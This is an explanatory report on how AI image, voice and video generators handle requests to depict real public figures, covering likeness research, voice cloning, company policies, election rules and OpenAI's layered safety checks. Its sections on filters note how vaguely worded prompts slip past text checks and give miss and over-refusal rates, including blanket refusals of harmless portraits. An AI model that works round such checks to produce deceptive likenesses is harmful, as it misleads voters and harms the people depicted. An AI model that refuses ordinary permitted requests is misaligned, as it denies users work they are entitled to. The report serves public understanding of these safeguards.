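# How Image, Voice and Video Generators Handle Requests to Depict Real Public Figures

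## What it means to ask a generator for a real person

Image, voice and video generators are AI systems that make pictures, speech or film on request, usually from a sentence or two of text. Users often ask for a real person, and the result can show that person's likeness, meaning a recognizable face, body or voice, in a scene that never took place. The companies behind these systems set rules for such requests. Many of the rules depend on whether the person is a public figure, someone living or dead who is widely known, such as a politician, actor or athlete. Each company defines "public figure" differently.

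In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) sorted 191 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, and 49 of the 56 instances of it used speech or video. The sample is old, and it probably leans towards famous victims, who attract more coverage.

### How a face or a voice gets into a generator

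Developers train an image generator on a huge collection of captioned pictures. When a name repeatedly appears with the same face, the model learns to associate the two, and typing the name later produces that face. Much of the training material comes from the open web. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the document in which the company describes its video model's risks and safeguards, lists publicly available internet data among the model's training sources. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists the same source for OpenAI's image models and adds that filters reduce the personal information in it.

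In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a person early versions of Stable Diffusion needed in their training data to produce a good likeness. Anyone could inspect that data. They counted the captioned pictures of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, had the model make 1,000 images of each person, and measured how closely the results resembled the real face. Then they ordered the people by number of training pictures and looked for the point where resemblance jumped. For politicians it came at 234 or 369 pictures, depending on the model version, and for celebrities at 364 or 527. Politicians probably needed fewer because they more often appear alone in the frame. The model produced poor likenesses of one woman who had 706 pictures but was alone in only six of them.

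Those models are several generations old, so the exact counts should not be applied to current products, but the pattern has held up better. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four image models on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries and on made-up near-copies of those names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. The models tended to produce the real face for a famous name and an invented face that suited the name for an unknown one. Likeness rose only moderately with fame and also varied by model. For one actress, the Stable Diffusion XL models produced a fair resemblance, while the Flux models produced a stranger.

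Generators therefore mostly can't depict a private person with a few dozen captioned photos online from a name alone. The same is true of many people who count as public. For the least famous tenth of the Wikipedia names, the researchers' test distinguished real names from invented ones no better than guessing, and that group may well include a county commissioner or a first-time candidate. A person can also become famous too recently to be well represented in the training data. *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), an October article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reported that Meta AI and Grok had both failed to draw Zohran Mamdani accurately while he was running for mayor of New York. Web access may narrow this gap. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), that product's "thinking mode" can use live search data when making an image.

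When the user supplies photos, a generator can depict a private person as well as a famous one. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) describes three current methods. With GPT-Image-2 or Google's Nano Banana 2, the user attaches one or more photos to the request, and the model works out the face from them anew each time. With an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, the user can instead train a small add-on on photos of one person and reuse it. The third method, which the researchers' own company sells, stores a profile of the person outside any particular model. With all three, a filter that checks only names will miss a politician whose photo is supplied without a name.

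Voice generators rely even more on samples of the person. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a speech model that copies a voice from three seconds of audio. The model learned how people talk in general from more than five million hours of speech, and the short clip supplies the particular speaker. The model either condenses the clip into a list of numbers that characterizes the voice, or takes the clip together with its transcript, which better preserves rhythm and intonation. The team released the model openly. Video generators are gaining the same ability. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a way to copy a voice from a single clip in models that generate video and sound together. Since a voicemail greeting is long enough to copy a voice from, private people's voices can be cloned almost as easily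 as those of public figures.

### Seven kinds of request

Suppose Dana Whitlock, an invented governor, is running for re-election after a bad flood. People might ask a generator for her in at least these ways.

| Kind of request | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Neutral portrait | A pupil wants a head-and-shoulders picture of Whitlock for a project on state government. |
| News illustration | An editor wants Whitlock in front of flooded houses, to run above an article on flood policy. |
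| Satire | A comedian wants Whitlock as a sea captain steering the state capitol onto the rocks. |
| Campaign's picture of its own candidate | Whitlock's staff want her stacking sandbags with volunteers. |
| Attack on an opponent | Her rival's staff want her asleep at her desk while water rises around it. |
| Fake endorsement | A stranger wants a video of Whitlock urging votes for a candidate she has never backed. |
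| Product scam | A fraudster wants her voice promising flood victims that an investment app will double their money. |

A fake endorsement is synthetic media in which a real person appears to back a candidate, cause or product without having done so. Most product scams combine a fake endorsement with theft.

Most of these have real-world counterparts. In one week of autumn 2025, CJR reported, Andrew Cuomo ran an advertisement with AI scenes of himself driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows, Donald Trump posted a video mocking Democratic leaders, and Gavin Newsom answered with videos of a cartoonishly oafish JD Vance. Marchal and colleagues found depictions of celebrities promoting fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes and of politicians aged to look unfit for office. The best-known American cases of 2024 were the robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice and the fake Taylor Swift endorsement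 of Trump.

Rules are hard to write because the picture alone seldom shows which kind it is. A photorealistic image of Whitlock standing knee-deep in a flooded street with a crate of bottled water is ordinary editorial art when it runs above a news article and is marked as an illustration. Her campaign can post it with "She was there", which is a lie if she wasn't. Her rival can use it to attack her with "A photo op while your home drowned". With the caption "Governor walks on water, nearly", it is a joke, at least to readers who recognize it as one. With a payment link and the words "Whitlock Flood Fund", it is a scam. The generator made the same file every time, and in most of these cases someone added the words that gave it its meaning later, in a different program.

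Audience matters as much as the caption. Cuomo's advertisement was so glossy that regular internet users recognized it as AI at once, but someone who sees a cropped still three weeks later has fewer clues. A crude cartoon of Whitlock is safer to circulate because hardly anyone will mistake it for a photograph.

Marchal and colleagues tried to bring order to this by asking whether the output shows a real person, whether that person appears to act in real time or sits in a still scene, and how someone uses the result. A generator's operator is least able to answer the last question. The researchers also found uses that broke no tool's terms but still risked deceiving people. In one case, campaign staff in Argentina altered images to make their own presidential candidate look strong and charismatic. A rule against harming the person in the picture would not cover that case, because the people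 it may mislead are the voters.

### Classifiers and similarity scores

No company can have staff read every request, so software makes most of the decisions. Much of this software consists of classifiers, which are programs that sort their input into categories. To build one, developers gather examples, label them ("sexual", "deceptive politics", "harmless"), and adjust the program until its scores agree with the labels. The classifier then gives each new request a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system refuses requests that score above a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.7, a request for Whitlock as a sea captain that scores 0.2 goes through, and one for Whitlock in handcuffs that scores 0.8 does not. Because the classifier scores requests by their resemblance to past examples, the system also refuses some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a teacher's request for a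 picture of a historical arrest. This kind of error is called over-refusal.

A classifier can report that a picture shows a politician in handcuffs. Deciding whether the face is Whitlock's is a different job, and the usual tool for it is a similarity score. A face-recognition model converts a face into a vector, which is just an ordered list of numbers, in such a way that two photos of one person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. Voice models do likewise; those in Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, mostly use 192 or 512 numbers per voice. Cosine similarity then measures how far two directions agree. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

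cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles, and negative for opposed ones.

An example with three numbers shows how this works. Suppose the reference photo of Whitlock gives the vector a = (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The vectors for three generated pictures also happen to have length 3, so the divisor is 3 × 3 = 9 each time.

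| Picture | Vector | Sum of products with a | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0.89 |
| Q | (1, −2, 2) | 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 | 0.44 |
| R | (2, −2, −1) | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.00 |

The next step is to choose a threshold, the score at which a pair counts as a match. Verma and colleagues set theirs by experiment. Among their reference photos, pairs showing the same person never scored below 0.56 and pairs showing different people never scored above 0.36, so they chose the midpoint, 0.46. At that threshold, P matches Whitlock, but Q and R do not. At a threshold of 0.40, Q would match too, though the score can't be used to tell whether Q shows the governor in poor light or a cousin.

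*A Tale of Two Errors*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the trade-off in setting a match threshold. A low threshold produces more false matches, and a high one produces more false non-matches, where the software fails to recognize the right person. The article suggests that one false match in 10,000 tries might be acceptable for unlocking a phone. But if a company compared every generated face with 10,000 protected people at that rate, and each comparison carried the risk independently, a picture of none of them would produce one false match on average. Real search systems are more complicated than a series of separate comparisons, but longer lists still need stricter thresholds, which miss more true likenesses.

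Generated faces tend to score lower than photographs on similarity to real photos of the same person. Verma and colleagues found that even for the most photographed celebrities, the similarity between generated and real images averaged only about 0.5, lower than for any pair of real photos of one person. A threshold tuned on photographs could therefore miss a fake even when most viewers would recognize the person depicted.

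The score also differs from likeness as people perceive it. Ren and colleagues report a match rate, the share of outputs at or above a given threshold, but they also show pictures to people who know the subject personally, because strangers miss small features that make a face look right. Alper and colleagues compared face scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.74 for white subjects, 0.44 for Black subjects and 0.36 for Asian subjects, and a weaker one for women than for men. An automatic check built on such scores would protect some politicians better than others. For voices, Chen and colleagues trained models under 35 different conditions and compared their scores with listeners' ratings of how alike two different speakers sounded. A model's accuracy at verifying speakers had almost no relation to how closely its scores followed the listeners' ratings (a rank correlation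 of 0.07). Very good verification software might therefore fail to match a soundalike to the real politician even when the voice fools voters.

### Where a company can act

A company that runs its own generator can intervene at five points: the rule, the request, the output, the label and the account. The safety stack is the set of checks that a request and its result pass through before the user sees anything. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 touches on all five points and is the example here, although OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.

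OpenAI's usage policies forbid deceptive political or sexual imagery of real people. Filters and other software safeguards are attempts to apply such rules to particular cases. The rules also bind users whom no filter catches, though that may have little practical effect.

When a user submits a request, a language model first checks the text against policy. A second system then examines the text and any uploaded photos together, since a harmless photo and a harmless-looking instruction can add up to a malicious edit. If either system blocks the request, the user may get an explicit refusal or simply no picture. Stopping Whitlock's fake endorsement at this stage takes the least work if the user states the purpose, but the checks work poorly if the user asks only for "the governor at a podium, smiling".

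The output check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. It can catch something the prompt's wording concealed, such as a recognizable face that no one named, but not a caption that someone adds later.

Labels apply to pictures the company has allowed. OpenAI attaches provenance data, which records that AI made the file, in an industry format called C2PA. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. A label doesn't prevent the sandbag picture, but it may help a journalist find out later where the picture came from.

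The account is the only one of the five points where a company can see a pattern across many requests. It can learn little from one picture of Whitlock beside a ballot box, but more from two hundred made in a night, each with a different governor. The company can warn or suspend the user, though OpenAI's card mentions suspension only in connection with repeated biological misuse, not political fakes.

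## The published rules and how they have changed

Of the five points at which a company can act, the written rule is the easiest for outsiders to inspect. Six companies with widely used image generators publish such rules: OpenAI, Google, Midjourney, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now called SpaceXSI). As of late 2026, most of these rules forbid particular uses, such as deceiving voters or humiliating the person shown, and none of the six companies publishes a general ban on pictures of living politicians or celebrities. In 2024, as CJR noted, Google and OpenAI did not allow AI images of public figures at all.

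### From blocked names to an opt-out list

Under OpenAI's older approach, DALL·E 3, the image model that was added to ChatGPT in autumn 2023, refused requests that named a public figure, whatever the picture was for. It refused to make a portrait of a governor for a school project, just as it refused to show the governor in handcuffs.

In February 2024, twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat AI fakes that deliberately trick voters. It covered only elections held that year, and a company could keep to it while still letting users draw politicians in harmless scenes. Midjourney was the only maker of a leading image generator that did not join, according to O'Brien (2024), in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, a report for the Associated Press. O'Brien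 also cites a March 2024 report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found problems with products from three signatories, OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI, as well as Midjourney. That report came too soon after the signing to show whether the companies kept to the accord over the year.

Midjourney acted on its own a month after the accord. On 13 March 2024, its chief executive, David Holz, told users that the company would clamp down on election-related images for a while. AP journalists who asked for an image of Joe Biden and Donald Trump shaking hands on a beach got a warning about a banned prompt, and a second attempt set off an abuse alert. Days earlier, users had made pictures of Trump in a tiny electric car and Biden eating ice cream. Holz did not spell out the new rule, and some users complained that the company had communicated it badly. He predicted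 that people who really wanted deepfakes would turn to other systems, tuned on specific people. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), testers could still get misleading pictures of both men from Midjourney. Midjourney's current *Community Guidelines* do not include a list of blocked names.

OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures on 25 March 2025, when it released a new image generator built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described the risks of the release, and Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) quoted its passage on public figures. OpenAI would still try to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, and its limits on violent, hateful and erotic material would apply to public figures as to anyone else. Public figures could also opt out. The Decoder's *OpenAI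 outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 already placed almost no restrictions on images.

An opt-out list names people whom a generator will not depict because they asked not to be; everyone else may be depicted. Joanne Jang, then in charge of model behavior at OpenAI, explained OpenAI's choice to use one in a post that BGR quoted. Jang wrote that OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough", so it let "anyone who can be depicted by our models" decide for themselves. That wording would include a little-known county commissioner whose face the model has learned. OpenAI's later guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (22 July 2025), offers the opt-out form to "public figures" without defining the term. It also does not specify what proof of identity OpenAI requires, whether an agent or an heir may apply, or whether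 the block extends to photos that users upload.

An opt-out list puts the work on the person depicted. A first-time candidate has to know the form exists and send it in before somebody makes the picture. The list also lets people block depictions that others have good reason to make. The guidance has no exception for satire or news, so if Dana Whitlock, the invented governor, opts out, the comedian and the newspaper editor can't generate images of her any more than the fraudster can.

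Google loosened its practice on images of public figures in October 2025 without changing its published policy. In September, Digital Camera World asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a photo of Trump, and Gemini replied that it could not create images of recognizable people. CJR found that after the October release of a new image generator, Gemini made realistic images of Trump, Biden, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo. The policy that applied both before and after the release, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dates from 17 December 2024 and has no specific rule on public figures. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described that version as a simplification that introduced no new policies and changed no enforcement. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which lists what the chatbot should avoid producing, had no entry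 for public figures or elections as of August 2026.

### Two reversals in 2026

xAI started with very few rules about real people. In January 2025, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* told users not to violate anyone's privacy or right of publicity (the legal right to control commercial use of one's name and face) and not to depict anyone pornographically. A year later the company faced widespread condemnation because users were having Grok produce sexualized images of real women and children. Researchers had counted thousands of such images an hour, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

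On 9 January 2026, the company limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of possible abusers but did not change what a subscriber could make. On 14 January, xAI announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. These applied to all users, paying or not, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The announcement did not cover images of a fully dressed politician in an invented scene.

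The written policy changed later. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, bans undressing real people, impersonating them deceptively, defaming them and portraying them in a false light. In American law, "false light" roughly means publicity that gives a seriously misleading impression of someone. The policy also bans fabricated endorsements, but has no clause on elections and no opt-out.

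On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image model that can blend several photos into one image, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026). One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a picture. Politicians and celebrities usually have public accounts, as do many private people. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify the people depicted and that anyone who objected had to opt out. The talent agency CAA demanded that Meta obtain consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out. Meta pointed to its protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. By 10 July it had withdrawn the feature, conceding in a statement carried by Euronext that it had "missed the mark".

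OpenAI's opt-out list did not draw a comparable reaction. One likely reason is that Meta's feature could also use ordinary users' own photos as source material, even if the model had never learned their faces.

Meta's remaining tool for putting people into pictures works by opt-in consent, meaning that a person may be depicted only after agreeing to it. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, as it stood in November 2026, people photograph themselves in the app and then choose who may use the result: only themselves, followers they approve, followers they follow back, or everyone. They get a notice when someone uses their likeness and can delete the picture. Users may also add other photos of themselves. Under terms that Meta (2025) published that July, software compares these with the live photos to verify that they show the same person, which makes it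 harder for users to add photos of a public figure to their own profiles.

These rules apply to people whom a user adds through the feature. The help page has no rule for a user who types a famous name into the prompt, so Whitlock could set her likeness to "only me" and still appear in a picture generated from her name. Of the fifteen public figures Meta AI was asked to depict in October 2025, it declined only Taylor Swift, CJR reported.

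### What the rules allow in late 2026

The table covers still images. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. The Microsoft entry is for Bing Image Creator. For undated pages, the table gives the month in which the page had this wording. None of the six companies distinguishes between politicians and celebrities in these rules, so the table has one column for both.

| Company and date | May users depict a living politician or celebrity? | Election-related bans | Who can opt out, and how |
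|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026; image guidance, July 2025 | Adults, yes, from a name. Without consent, not in ways that could confuse authenticity | Scaled campaign messaging, election interference, discouraging people from voting | Public figures, through an online form |
| Google, December 2024 | No specific rule. Bans undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Misleading claims about democratic processes, meant to deceive | No opt-out in the policy; the person depicted can complain afterwards |
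| Midjourney, June 2026 | Not banned as such. Bans images that could harass, defame or harm, and offensive images of public figures | Images for political campaigns or meant to influence an election | No opt-out in the guidelines |
| Meta, November 2026 | No rule for typed names. People added through the likeness feature must have given permission | None in the generator's help page; separate rules for ads and posts | Anyone can withhold permission in the likeness feature; no opt-out for typed names |
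| SpaceXSI (xAI), August 2026 | No general ban. Bans deceptive impersonation, false light and sexualized images | None specific to elections; bans fabricated endorsements | No opt-out in the policy |
| Microsoft, March 2026 | No specific rule. Bans degrading or deceptive content | Deceptive content about election integrity or civic participation | No opt-out in the policy |

The generator bans in the third column apply all year. No company has a published rule that further restricts its image generator in the weeks before a vote, although Midjourney imposed such restrictions for a time in 2024.

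OpenAI treats typed names and uploaded photos differently. Under the July 2025 guidance, users may not edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent, but they may generate a public figure by name unless that person has opted out. Read literally, this lets the pupil ask ChatGPT for a portrait of Whitlock but not upload her official photo and ask it to change the background. The usage policies also prohibit using another person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI does not say how much confusion would break this rule. The editor's picture of Whitlock in floodwater looks like a photograph, and whether it confuses anyone depends on the caption.

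Google's rules depend on the user's intention. The policy forbids impersonating someone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", and its clause on democratic processes also applies only where there is intent to deceive. An honest joke about a politician therefore seems safe, and Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. But the enforcement page of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse, with no exception for public figures. Read literally, that would include illustrating a news article about a governor without the governor's permission, which newspapers rarely seek.

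Rules against insults could prohibit a good deal of ordinary political humor. Midjourney says "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" may break its rules. Microsoft prohibits insults and demeaning images aimed at individuals, and Google prohibits "the insulting of others". A cartoon of Whitlock steering the state capitol onto the rocks is a deliberate insult. None of the three companies explains how it distinguishes ridicule of a politician's record from personal abuse, so the person or automated system applying the rule has to decide.

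The rules on fake endorsements are clearer, though only OpenAI and SpaceXSI ban them by name. Google, Midjourney and Microsoft would have to rely on their broader bans on deception, which cover obvious cases such as a video of Whitlock urging people to vote for a candidate she has never backed. It is less clear whether those bans cover a picture that only implies support, such as one of her smiling beside the candidate at a rally.

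People whose faces end up in a picture have few remedies outside OpenAI's form. Google runs a complaint process for anyone who believes another user generated or altered their likeness in the Gemini app without their explicit consent. The complainant must be an adult with a personal Google account, pass a selfie check and upload the image. The complaint cannot be submitted if Google's software classifies the image as not made by Google's AI. If a complaint succeeds, the user who made the picture may lose their account, but the process offers no way to have the picture removed and does not stop other users from requesting the same face. Because the selfie must match the person shown, a press secretary cannot complain on Whitlock's behalf, and relatives cannot complain on behalf of a dead actor.

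Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator Terms of Use* mention real people's legal rights mainly to disclaim responsibility for them. Microsoft gives no assurance that later use of a picture will respect anyone's privacy or publicity rights, and users agree to cover the company's losses if they break the terms or the law.

Midjourney warns users that its software may let through a request that breaks the rules, so the published rules are a poor guide to what a generator will produce.

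### OpenAI's rules for campaigns

OpenAI is the only one of the six whose generator rules define political campaigning. Its ban on campaigning dates back to at least 2024, when the company did not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying, saying it did not yet know how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion. That year, the Mozilla Foundation found that someone with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription could still produce personalized campaign ads in about five minutes.

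OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated on 20 October, sets two main rules. Advertisers may not run political ads in ChatGPT during this election cycle, and no one may use OpenAI's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging", including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The second rule applies wherever the material appears, so a campaign may not mass-produce pictures with OpenAI's tools and run them on Facebook.

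OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help article, gives examples. If Whitlock's staff used ChatGPT, they could:

- write internal memos and plan events
- summarize polls and public records
- draft a speech or script that a person will deliver
- brainstorm slogans
- analyze data for budgeting or policy work

They could not use it to write campaign emails, texts or robocalls, to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a chatbot that answers voters' questions. Messages tailored to particular groups of voters are prohibited even if a staff member reads each one before it is sent. The article also prohibits fake endorsements, fake testimonials and deceptive synthetic media. The restrictions cover both direct and implied advocacy, and they apply to all users, not just official campaigns. OpenAI says they are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt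 to AI.

The article doesn't define "scaled". OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messaging at scale or automates its distribution. By that test, a single picture of Whitlock stacking sandbags, made by hand for a leaflet, looks permissible. But the list of prohibited examples includes "posts" and "ads" with no minimum number, and one post can reach a million people. The picture is therefore fine if "scaled" refers to the number of versions, but may not be if it refers to the size of the audience. The same uncertainty applies to the comedian's cartoon, because the rule also covers the comedian and the cartoon arguably implies a vote against Whitlock.

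These restrictions were in place well before the vote on 3 November 2026. OpenAI had published the definition of campaigning by June. The usage policies that took effect on 20 November came too late for the midterms, but the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which still applied on election day, bans political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and demobilization (discouraging people from voting) in the same words. Since the October 2026 update, OpenAI has returned cartoon-like illustrations when users ask for scenes of election interference. OpenAI also supports a bill in Congress, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Such a law could apply to a person who adds a false caption to a picture after it has been generated.

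### What other companies required for the midterms

Meta also published rules for the midterms, on 19 February 2026, but they cover what people post and advertise on Facebook and Instagram, not what Meta's own generator may draw. Meta (2026) requires political advertisers to go through an authorization process, say who paid and, "in certain cases", disclose that they used AI. It also blocks new political ads in the last week of the campaign, reasoning that opponents would have too little time to contest new claims. Ads that have already run can continue.

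Meta's disclosure rule dates from late 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it covered realistic AI-altered images of people or events in political ads but exempted minor edits such as resizing. Google had announced a similar rule for ads on YouTube and its other platforms two months earlier. In its current standards, *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, Meta says it will reject ads that lack a required disclosure. Since 1 June 2026, it has also used software to detect media made with other companies' AI tools.

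The disclosure duty is narrower for unpaid posts. Meta requires users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they created or altered digitally, but not still pictures. Meta may label a picture itself if it detects signs of AI. A rival's supporter would therefore have to disclose a photorealistic AI-generated video of Whitlock asleep at her desk, but not a still picture of the same scene.

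Some members of Congress criticized Meta's preparations in the *Meta Election Integrity Letter* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026), sent on 17 August. They warned that AI had made it possible to mass-produce fabricated political content, and pointed to deepfakes in the Senate races in Texas and Georgia. They called Meta's approach "inadequate", partly because the company had ended its US fact-checking program, which had worked with more than 90 independent organizations (IANS, 2026).

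Midjourney has the broadest ban on campaign images. Its guidelines forbid images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election", but do not define a political campaign. They make no exception for small numbers of images, images of a campaign's own candidate or honestly labeled images. Google's and Microsoft's generator policies each have a single clause on deception about elections or democratic processes, and Google's was nearly two years old by election day.

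The companies' rules would therefore treat Whitlock's sandbag picture differently. Midjourney bans it because her staff would be making it for a campaign. Whether OpenAI allows it depends on the meaning of "scaled". Google, Microsoft and SpaceXSI have no rule aimed at campaign pictures, so whether they allow it depends on whether it deceives anyone, which it might if she never lifted a sandbag. Meta has no generator rule that addresses it, but if her staff paid to promote the picture on Facebook, they would probably have to disclose that AI made it.

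## How an image request is screened

A ban on fake endorsements works only if software can recognize them. Suppose a user uploads an official photo of Dana Whitlock to ChatGPT and asks for a photorealistic picture of her on a rally stage, holding up the hand of a Senate candidate she has never backed. Anyone can download the photo, and politicians routinely pose this way, so the request contains no obvious lie. OpenAI's safety stack has to determine whether to generate the image.

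The checks change with each version of the product. OpenAI published its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, and its card for Images 2.5 is dated 8 September. The next version came out on 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI's card for that version covers its safeguards and safety evaluations, but most ChatGPT pictures made in the last weeks of the campaign probably went through the version 2.5 checks.

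### From the chat window to the account

In ChatGPT, the user writes to a chat model, which can decline a request before it reaches the image model. In March 2025, OpenAI tested its GPT-4o image generator on requests meant to provoke mistakes, both with its prompt and output filters alone and with the chat model's refusals added. The refusals cut the rate of unsafe results from 3.1% to 2.5% but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%, which was a poor trade-off. These figures are for a product that is now long out of date.

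The system next checks the text. Version 2.0 used safety classifiers for this, and version 2.5 uses a language model, which can apply a policy written in ordinary sentences. For the rally picture, a language model might identify a raised hand beside a candidate as an endorsement, which a classifier trained on cruder examples could miss. Neither can determine from the text whether Whitlock has actually endorsed the candidate.

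If the request gets this far, it goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, which examines all the text and images the user has supplied. Checking the photo and instructions together is new in version 2.5, and OpenAI now describes the model as trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as policy. Neither card explains how the model would recognize the woman in the photo as a governor, or whether it compares uploaded faces with the opt-out list.

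The same model then inspects the finished picture. This check matters most when the image model adds something the user didn't specify. If a user requests a rally, the image model may well add a banner, and a banner reading "Whitlock's choice for Senate" turns an ambiguous handshake into an explicit claim of endorsement.

The last step is monitoring accounts. OpenAI has expanded both its online monitoring, which works while the user waits, and its offline monitoring, which reviews activity later. For elections, OpenAI says its investigators look for patterns of misuse, including covert influence operations, and that it restricts or terminates access when it finds abuse. It has published reports on such investigations since February 2024. Its election page doesn't list how many accounts it has closed over pictures of politicians, so outsiders can't use the page to judge how much this step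 deters misuse.

### What OpenAI's tests measure

Both cards report tests on adversarial prompts, which OpenAI wrote to produce pictures that break its policies. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had the image model generate the pictures, then measured which ones each check would have caught. A separate AI grader decided which pictures broke policy, by consensus over ten judgments. OpenAI ran the test in the standard mode and in thinking mode, where the system reasons and can use tools before it generates a picture.

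| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of those, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
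| All pictures either harmless or caught | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

Most of the 99.1% in the bottom row comes from prompts that didn't produce a bad picture. When the image model did produce one, the checks stopped it 96.1% of the time in standard mode. The image check caught most of these, and the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, about 20 bad pictures would have got past both. The actual number was 27, so the checks tend somewhat to miss the same pictures.

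The two checks caught a smaller share of the bad pictures made in thinking mode than in the other mode. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, so it made far fewer bad pictures. Those it still made were harder to catch, probably because it had already avoided the blatant ones. In both modes, slightly under 1% of all attempts ended in a bad picture that neither check would have stopped.

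OpenAI's September card has separate figures for politics, which the April card does not. They cover Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind Images 2.5, with Images 2.0 as a baseline.

| Policy area | Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Bad picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All areas | 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| All areas | 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
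| Political | 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Political | 2.5 Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Political | 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Other | 2.5 Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Other | 2.5 Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Other | 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

Whitlock's rally picture could belong in "Political", which OpenAI doesn't define, or in "Other", which includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards. The table therefore doesn't show a success rate for fake endorsements.

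The political numbers are also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 282 prompts in which Sunburst let one bad picture through, Flare two and the old version three. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant and warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

A larger doubt is whether the pictures counted as harmless really were. About nine in ten of the political prompts, all written to break the rules, produced a picture that the test counted as harmless. The image model may have made some of these pictures milder than intended, but others may only look innocent. A picture of Whitlock on a stage with a candidate shows nothing violent, sexual or illegal, so a grader without information about whom she supports could pass it. OpenAI says it now judges outcomes by their real risk of harm, not just by whether they match a category.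 That should reduce needless blocking, but it requires the grader to predict how someone will use the picture.

Figures from different cards aren't directly comparable either. Images 2.0 let through just under 0.9% in its own card, but 1.64% as the baseline in September, five months later. The tests evidently differed in their prompts, grading or safeguards, so a reader comparing the cards' headline numbers could see progress or decline where there was none.

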